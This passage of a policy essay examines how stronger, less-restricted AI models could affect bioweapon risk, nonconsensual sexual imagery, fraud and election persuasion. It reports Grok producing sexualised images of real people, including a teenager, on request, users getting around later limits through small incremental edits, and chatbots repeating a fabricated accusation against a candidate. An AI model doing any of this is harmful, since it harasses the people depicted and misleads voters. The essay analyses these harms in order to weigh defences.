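Some defences work whatever model an attacker uses. The most important is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which biologists routinely buy from specialist companies or print on a benchtop machine. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. This may stop a novice with a perfect plan from getting the materials. Greenblatt thought much better screening could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, but not from models capable of advanced weapons research.

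AI companies want governments to require nucleic acid synthesis screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed in June by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The signatories saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would meaningfully erode. US senator Jon Ossoff (2026) quoted that passage to the White House later that month.

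The United States has since tightened its rules, but only for people who receive federal research money. An earlier framework from April 2024, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, also made screening a condition of funding, and a presidential order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main changes:

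- Federally funded life scientists must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, where the old framework relied on suppliers' own assurances.
- Suppliers must verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
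- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be barred from more for up to five years.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both customers the policy covers and customers it doesn't may decide to screen everyone, but those that serve only private buyers have little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding it may not get.

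American law does not require every seller to check its orders, but two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the rest of the market. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill, introduced on 31 August, as still in committee. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in January, and NTI wants the next Congress to combine them and pass them early in its term.

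Specialists broadly welcome the new policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University calling the move to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder but finds some of its wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it applies only in the United States and does not cover every way to obtain a dangerous germ.

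Other governments are working on their own rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. It suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want to sell to American laboratories.

A determined buyer needs only one supplier that does not screen orders and customers. Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds work on biological security, wants more than 80% of suppliers to do both by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Because up to a fifth might still not do so, the foundation also wants rules that keep would-be attackers from finding out which ones don't.

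Screening software also has to keep up with AI. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, reports encouraging results for recently updated software against AI-altered sequences, but calls for new approaches. Google DeepMind has built a trial watermark for AI-designed proteins that doesn't spoil their function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. It could help suppliers recognise such designs, but only if the designer used a tool that adds the watermark.

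If screening fails, the remaining defences are detecting an outbreak early, tracing who caused it and treating people quickly. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) makes these defences central to its strategy, partly because attackers have less reason to attempt an attack that is likely to fail or be traced. Gronvall also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic too. A stronger model could speed up the design of a vaccine, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it. Even if attackers and vaccine researchers got the same model on the same day and used it equally well, there would still be a dangerous delay before a vaccine reached people.

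## What would it change for fraud, harassment and sexual images?

Many people want other people's money and some want to humiliate a person they know, while very few want to start an epidemic. Fraud and harassment also don't take rare skill. One mainstream product has already had looser limits on sexual images made without consent. In the winter of 2025 to 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI let users alter photographs of real people with few effective safeguards.

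### What Grok allowed

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on the social network X and replies publicly when users mention it. In December 2025 xAI added image editing. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread.

People could already make such images, but it took more effort. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps: find a capable tool, obtain a photograph of the target, generate the image in private, and publish it somewhere else. Grok reduced these to one public request, because the photograph was often on X already and Grok's reply published the result.

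xAI had several reasons for looser rules. Musk wanted a "maximally truth-seeking" chatbot with fewer guardrails than its rivals, as Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported. There was also a commercial motive. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, report that the company embraced sexual material to attract users and ignored internal warnings. Staff on one team had to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and disturbing content.

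Grok was more permissive than Musk said it should be. He said its adult mode should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as in R-rated films, but not of real people, according to RobotDyn's *Elon Musk and Grok’s Daring Adventure in AI Censorship*. The scandal therefore came partly from safeguards that failed to enforce the company's own rule. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

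### How many images it made

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 of Grok's posts and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, used a Google model to describe each of 20,000 images.

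| Count | Dates | What it counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65% |

Applying these shares to all the images Grok posted gives about 1.8 million sexualised images by the newspaper's count and 3 million by CCDH's. Much of the difference comes from CCDH's broader definition, which includes men and children.

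CCDH's widely quoted estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is extrapolated from a sample. The group found 101 such images, about 0.5% of the sample, and applied that rate to the total number of images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives that total as 4.6 million. With a sample of this size, chance variation means the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but CCDH's definition included swimwear, so some of the images may not meet the legal definition. In separate evidence of serious abuse, the Internet Watch Foundation found that people had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

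None of the three counts measured consent directly, since a classifier cannot tell whether the people shown agreed, but Bouchaud's data on how people used Grok gives a strong hint. 97.5% of replies that mentioned Grok were to someone else's post, though that figure covers every use of Grok, including fact-checking. Only 6% of the images showed a recognisable public figure, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

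This also made the images a form of harassment. The person in the photograph could find the altered version underneath their own post, where friends and strangers could see it too. In one case Bouchaud describes, a teenager asked Grok for a harmless picture of herself, and Grok complied when men then used the same thread to request degrading and sexual versions.

### After the restrictions

X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying users on 8 January, which cut the number of images significantly. About a week later, X said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reported that the ban applied where such images were illegal.

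The new limits had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits also did not cover Grok's own app and website. Reuters reported in February that nine of its reporters had uploaded clothed photographs of themselves or colleagues, and that Grok still made sexualised versions in private even when told that the person had not consented (summarised in Gairola, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*).

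To measure what remained in public, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March and examined 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a researcher confirmed that in 1,526 a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. Those 1,526 were 3.05% of the conversations examined, or 2.94% excluding 57 in which people seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves.

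The 65% and 3% figures measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show the effect of the restrictions. CCDH counted anything that looked sexual, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests. Fontana's team also had no data from before the restrictions, and relied on one person for the final check to limit how many people had to look at the material.

Their data on users is more useful for deciding what to do. The confirmed cases came from 839 people, and the nine most active were responsible for 20.3% of the cases. X could have prevented those by suspending the nine users' accounts, if they had not opened new ones. Filtering is harder, because many users asked for a series of small changes that each looked innocent. To detect this, a filter has to check the original photograph and the whole conversation.

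Victims could not rely on platforms to remove the images either. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported sexual images on X as non-consensual. X removed none of them within three weeks, but it quickly removed images that the researchers reported for copyright infringement.

### What regulators have done

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations in January, and California's attorney general opened one under state law. By March, French prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites.

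Ofcom, the British regulator, acted quickly at first, contacting X on 5 January and opening a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October, when the regulator narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had not yet issued even a provisional finding. It can fine X up to 10% of the company's worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to block the site.

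The European Commission opened its own case early in the year under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 3 December it had still not reached a decision. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or closely tied to it, so X had to include it. In July the Commission accepted changes that X had proposed, but these concerned an earlier €120 million fine (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026).

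Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has also barred companies from offering AI systems without adequate safeguards against making sexual images of people without their consent, or any sexual images of children. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).

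On the day the EU's ban on AI "nudification" began, nine of the ten most popular sites were still available there. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten sites together had more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. A first-day check is weak evidence of how well the ban will work. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent these tools from spreading. This may achieve more than pursuing each site, because the sites need some way to reach customers.

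Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law before it had enforced its existing ones. I find that persuasive for X, a large company with a known address and a lot of revenue to lose, but less so for small anonymous sites, which the Digital Services Act's rules for very large platforms do not cover.

### Downloadable image models

Grok could cause this harm without being more capable than other models. Use rose 14-fold after a famous man posted a picture, and fell when X began charging for it. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told Conger and colleagues that earlier tools "never had the distribution, ease of use or the integration" that Grok had.

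Open-weight image models provide a comparison because they have had almost no enforceable restrictions for years. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask for sexual images of specific people and other users make them. Over 41 days in early 2026, the study found 24,105 sexual images and videos that AI had probably made or altered.

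That is about 590 a day. By the newspaper's lower estimate, Grok posted around 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, more than 300 times as many. The comparison exaggerates the difference in harm, since the 4chan material was sexually explicit and many of Grok's pictures showed people in swimwear. It also leaves out images people made with downloaded models and kept private or posted elsewhere. Even so, a mainstream product with weak safeguards reached far more people than this board did.

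Skill explains part of the difference. Most people asking for images on 4chan couldn't make them, and relied on a small group who had the hardware and knew how to use it. The most productive member of that group made 780 items. On X, anyone who could type a sentence could make the images with Grok, without help. In the formula for added danger, Grok mainly increased N, the number of people who would attempt the abuse, and posting the results in public increased H, the harm to each victim.

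People on 4chan were also using older models. The Stable Diffusion family, whose main versions date from 2022 and 2023, accounted for 42.4% of the fully AI-generated images that Cui and colleagues traced. People who want to abuse someone with still images have therefore had a good enough tool for years, and a stronger one would add little.

Wan, an open-weight video model, produced about two-thirds of the videos. It can animate a single photograph, whereas older methods of imitating a particular person needed about 20. Making videos with such a model at home takes roughly three times as much graphics memory as making still images. A more efficient model would let more people make videos, and a better one would produce longer videos that are harder to recognise as fake.

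Cui and colleagues also argue that easier tools have shifted the abuse from celebrities to ordinary people, who made up 55.8% of the targets they found, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. I would discount that comparison heavily, because the earlier research drew on sites that favoured celebrities, including one that allowed no other targets, whereas the newer figure comes from 4chan, where people can ask for images of anyone. The 55.8% is still alarming, because an ordinary person has fewer ways than a celebrity to find the images or force anyone to remove them.

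The greatest difference between Grok and a downloaded model is that harm from the downloaded model is harder to stop. X reduced the number of sexual images Grok produced within days by changing a setting. Of the sexual AI models that Cui and colleagues found shared on the board, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once, but people could still download them elsewhere.

### Fraud

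A fraudster has to find a victim, make contact, win their trust, persuade them to pay and then get the money out of reach. AI can help with the first four steps. The last step depends mostly on banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and the people who lend criminals their accounts.

Reported losses from internet crime are large, but AI's share of them is uncertain. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, from about 860,000 complaints. Many victims never report, so the true total is higher. The figure covers all kinds of internet crime and does not separate out scams that used AI.

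In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters faked the faces and voices of senior colleagues. They did this with the tools of nearly three years ago, though a single case doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

Experiments show the separate steps of a scam more clearly. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent 101 people emails designed to make them click a link. Of those who got a generic scam email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails that human experts had tailored to each recipient, and also 54% for emails that AI had researched and written without help. With only about 25 people in each group, the true rates could differ from these by some 20 percentage points. Someone who clicks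 a link also may not lose money. The experiment is still good evidence that by 2024 a model could research a person and write them a tailored email, which had previously taken an expert's time.

Voice cloning had reached a similar point a year later. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. They recognised an AI voice as artificial about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A parent who gets a frightened call from their child's number would probably do worse than someone listening carefully in an experiment.

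These results limit how much a stronger model could add to a single message or a short call. If AI emails already work about as well as an expert's, better prose will not make many more people click. Removing restrictions also adds little here. A reminder about an unpaid invoice reads the same whether or not the invoice is real, so a restricted model will often write one for a criminal who doesn't explain its purpose.

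Extra capability could matter most in long conversations. In romance and investment scams, criminals may talk to a victim for weeks before asking for much money, which takes workers. A model that could keep up thousands of these conversations, remember what it had told each person and adapt when someone became suspicious would replace most of that labour. Monitoring on a closed service could catch the same script running across many accounts, but it would not cover a model running on the criminals' own computers. I expect a stronger unrestricted model to make more difference to this kind of fraud than to phishing emails, although the experiments on emails and voices did not test this.

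The difficulty of moving money would still limit how much criminals gain from a stronger model. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people reply to a gang whose workers can handle only 200 conversations. If 5% of those 200 people pay $2,000 each, the gang takes $20,000. With a model that handles all 1,000 conversations equally well, it would take $100,000. But if the gang's bank accounts can receive only $60,000 before the banks freeze them, it gets three times as much money as before from five times as many conversations.

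This limit is not fixed, because a gang with more money can recruit more account holders, and a model could help it find them. Banks can tighten the limit by delaying large first payments to unfamiliar accounts and sharing information about suspicious ones. These measures also work against scammers who don't use AI, and banks can introduce them without knowing which model criminals use.

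## What would it do to news, persuasion and elections?

A stronger model with fewer restrictions might help political operators produce more content, more convincing content or more false content. Campaigns could also use long conversations with the model to win votes, much as fraudsters could use them to win a victim's trust. Leading models can already do much of this work, and their rules allow a good deal of it, so a release would probably change political persuasion less than it would change computer attacks. The largest change may be that covert operators could work without a company monitoring them.

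### More content

By May 2024 several influence operations were using ChatGPT to write posts and comments. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reported that OpenAI had found two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. Their operators had no trouble producing text, but none of the operations scored above 2 on a scale that rates impact from 1 (lowest) to 6.

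Some operations exposed since then have tried harder to reach people. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 invented news stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes a researcher who said the stories were convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

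OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website carried copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia. The operators used ChatGPT for promotional posts that sent people to the site and made the project look busier than it was. ChatGPT had not written the site's articles, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

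A stronger model could help most with running fake accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation in which people asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage accounts on several platforms. A model that could run hundreds of believable accounts by itself would replace staff, although platforms could still detect and close them.

Fewer restrictions would add little to the supply of text, because anyone can already download a model that writes well. But they would make influence operations harder to find. OpenAI could investigate such operations because they used its service, but an operation that uses a downloaded model leaves traces only where its posts appear. Influence operations already divide their work among AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for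 what seemed to be other companies' video models.

The published cases also underrepresent the most careful operators, because a company can describe only the operations it has caught, and these operators are the hardest to catch.

### More convincing content

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, which involved 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 707 issues and 19 models, from very small open-weight ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced of early 2025.

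Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points in a typical setting. The most persuasive combination of settings produced an estimated shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. These are points on a scale of agreement, so a 10-point shift doesn't mean that 10% of people would vote differently.

GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

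The researchers also tested what makes a model persuasive:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | +1.59 points | Larger models were more accurate if their later training was the same |
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | +3.50 points | Share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 points |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | +2.32 points | Share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points |
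| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | +2.29 points | For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate, against 78% with other instructions |

Model size affected persuasion less than many people had feared. Each tenfold increase in training computation adds about 1.59 points, so a hundredfold increase adds about 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed were equal in size, differed by more than that because of their later training. Among models that companies had refined by their own methods, size had no reliable effect. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points.

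Weak models can also become good persuaders. The method in the table's third row drafts at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model chooses the one it predicts will change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. A group with modest computing power could copy the method, but it would need a lot of data. The researchers trained the second model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations.

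In experiments, talking to an AI model shifted people's choice of candidate, which they may hold more firmly than their views on policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran the experiments during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and their preferences moved more than they typically do after a video advertisement. In the American experiment, about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. However, Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants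 knew the model would try to persuade them, so a real campaign might get different results.

Later experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled people. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model.

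| People competing with the models | Number | Their effect on opinion | The models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

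The coached debaters had practised against the model that beat them and seen what it would have written in their place. They still lost.

The models' main advantage was how much they could say. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

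In a separate test, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. So models can affect what people do as well as what they say in surveys, at least when little is at stake.

Most of the effect had worn off five to ten months later. The models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

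Releasing a model with fewer restrictions would probably do little to make political arguments more convincing. The commercial models in these experiments already argued for whatever position the researchers assigned. A more capable model might find better arguments, but current models already write faster than anyone can read, and people would still have only a few minutes to give to any extra claims.

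### More false content

The most persuasive settings in the 2025 experiments were also among the least accurate. In those settings, 29.7% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in an average setting. The researchers used an AI system to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings of a sample closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a co-author of both 2025 papers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model told to keep producing facts may run out of accurate ones.

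Developers can make persuasive models more accurate. Training open-weight models on examples of successful conversations raised their share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without making them less persuasive. But a developer who only wants to win arguments has little reason to do this, because audiences rarely notice false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

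The errors may also be uneven across the political spectrum. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions.

Restrictions matter more for fake photographs than for written argument. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that they consistently challenged election conspiracy theories. But chatbots were much more willing to make false evidence. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes a report in *The Atlantic* that several chatbots, when tested, produced realistic photographs of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox.

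OpenAI later changed its approach, and by 20 October ChatGPT answered requests for pictures of election interference with cartoon-like illustrations, according to the company's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). A less restricted model would produce realistic pictures. People can already download image models that have no such rule, so a release would mainly save them effort and give them better pictures.

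### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI used to assess how persuasive its models were before releasing them. On 15 April 2025 it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and when it must add safeguards. The framework still covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, not possible with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. To count as severe, a harm must kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit these criteria, but did not go through them one by one. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society. Instead of tracking persuasion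 under the framework, it would rely on its rules against political manipulation, limits on campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

The definition of severe harm settles much of the matter in advance, because a distorted election is hard to express in deaths or dollars.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports specialists' reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects political fakes, called it a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children or people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop a risk from their policies just as their models approached it. Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had also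 left persuasion off its secondary list of abilities that need more research.

One safety researcher, whom Goldman and Kahn do not name, thought the decision was reasonable. He said persuasion was hard to test before release, and that its danger was vaguer than that of a biological or computer attack.

His point about testing is weaker now. AISI has since supported experiments that measure persuasion in thousands of conversations, and a developer could run a smaller version before each release. It is still hard to predict how a 13-point shift in a survey would affect an election.

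OpenAI has partly returned to the subject to comply with European and Californian law. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as a systemic risk. It calls OpenAI's approach exploratory, sets no danger levels, and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. That preference is defensible for a service that OpenAI runs. But developers can't monitor a model that people have downloaded, so those who release open-weight models have more need of the tests that OpenAI dropped.

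OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* already allows a campaign to use the company's tools to draft speeches, scripts and talking points that a person will deliver, and to think up slogans. The campaign may not use them to produce messages on a large scale, build a chatbot that talks to voters, or decide which voter should receive which message. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* notes that OpenAI's formal policy is stricter and bans any use for political campaigning.

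Almost anyone can already get a good political argument from a leading model, so looser rules would mostly permit automation. A campaign could connect the model to its text-messaging system and have it argue with thousands of voters at once. Some campaigns reportedly use AI for such conversations already, according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. The restrictions prevent more in cybersecurity, because Fable 5.2's classifiers block access to the dangerous skill itself.

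### AI in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI heavily before the November 2026 elections. By mid-October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found more than 220 advertisements with AI-generated material. Most did not disclose this to viewers, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that most came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. No federal rule covered the use of AI in these advertisements (Dale Leal, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, 2026).

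The two totals imply average spending of about $620,000 per advertisement. Making a short video with AI costs very little, so most of that money presumably bought airtime.

Republicans then lost badly. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use the technology. James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, won his Senate race despite being one of the candidates opponents most often imitated in deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of a person's face or voice.

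These results suggest that any advantage from the advertisements was too small to save the party that used AI most from defeat. They don't prove that the advertisements had no effect, because a candidate can win despite losing some votes to a fake.

Foreign operators also targeted Talarico. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone posted a video that falsely accused him of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account. Researchers connected the video, which was probably AI-generated, to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers. In the previous election, the group had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate.

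The morning after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to people who asked about it. The operators had posted one video, and these restricted products spread its claim to a second audience. The operators had not needed a stronger model or one with fewer restrictions.

### Supply, demand and distribution

Sceptics argue that extra content makes little difference because false stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, and adding more doesn't give people more time to read. In their view, misinformation spreads when people want stories that suit their existing opinions and someone can put those stories in front of them.

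Spending on advertisements fits this argument, as do the early influence operations that had plenty of text but little impact. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also point out that the number of people who see a piece of online content varies much more than its power to persuade each of them.

Suppose a campaign offers a chatbot to a million voters. If 1% of them use it and 4% of those switch their vote to its candidate, the campaign gains 400 votes. With a model that is 25% more persuasive, it gains 500. With the original model and 5% of voters using it, the gain is 2,000. If the conversations took place ten months before the election and only 14% of the effect lasted, as in the 2026 experiments, the original gain of 400 votes would shrink to 56.

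Getting people to talk to a model about politics is also difficult. The researchers paid their participants, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have such a long, demanding discussion.

Chatbots weaken the sceptics' argument because people go to them with their own questions. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that about half of American adults use chatbots. Millions ask them about elections, and some chatbots have given wrong voting information or recommended candidates. An operator who gets a false claim into a chatbot's answers doesn't have to build an audience, and people may find the claim more credible than a stranger's post because it answers a question they asked.

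New accusations are the hardest for chatbots to handle. For the first few hours, the false claim may be the only information available, which researchers call a data void. The Council on Foreign Relations article says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 deliberately targeted the chatbots or just benefited from them. A deliberate attempt would take few resources to repeat.

Personal agents, which carry out tasks for their users over days or weeks, could weaken the argument further. An agent that chooses someone's news controls part of what they see. It could also bring up politics in many short exchanges, so users wouldn't have to agree to a long debate. It is still unknown whether the effects of such exchanges accumulate, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

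They also warn that the companies behind such systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access. Less restricted models would reduce that power, because people could run an assistant that no large company controls. But these models would also make it easier to offer the public an assistant with a hidden political purpose.

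Cheap persuasion also has legitimate uses. It could help a small charity compete with a rich one, and accurate conversations could leave voters better informed. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell University and MIT which found that talking to a chatbot can lead people to question conspiracy theories. A stronger model might also be better at noticing that a claim rests on one unknown account, but its developer would still have to make it tell the user. Companies with ample resources to do this still released products that repeated the Talarico accusation.

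### Labels and watermarks

Developers mark AI-generated images in two main ways. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches signed information about where an image came from. SynthID, a digital watermark, puts an invisible pattern in the image itself. The attached information can include more detail, but the watermark can survive changes such as a screenshot. OpenAI uses both and has previewed a public tool that checks whether an image came from its products. The company concedes that such tools "aren't a complete solution" to election deception.

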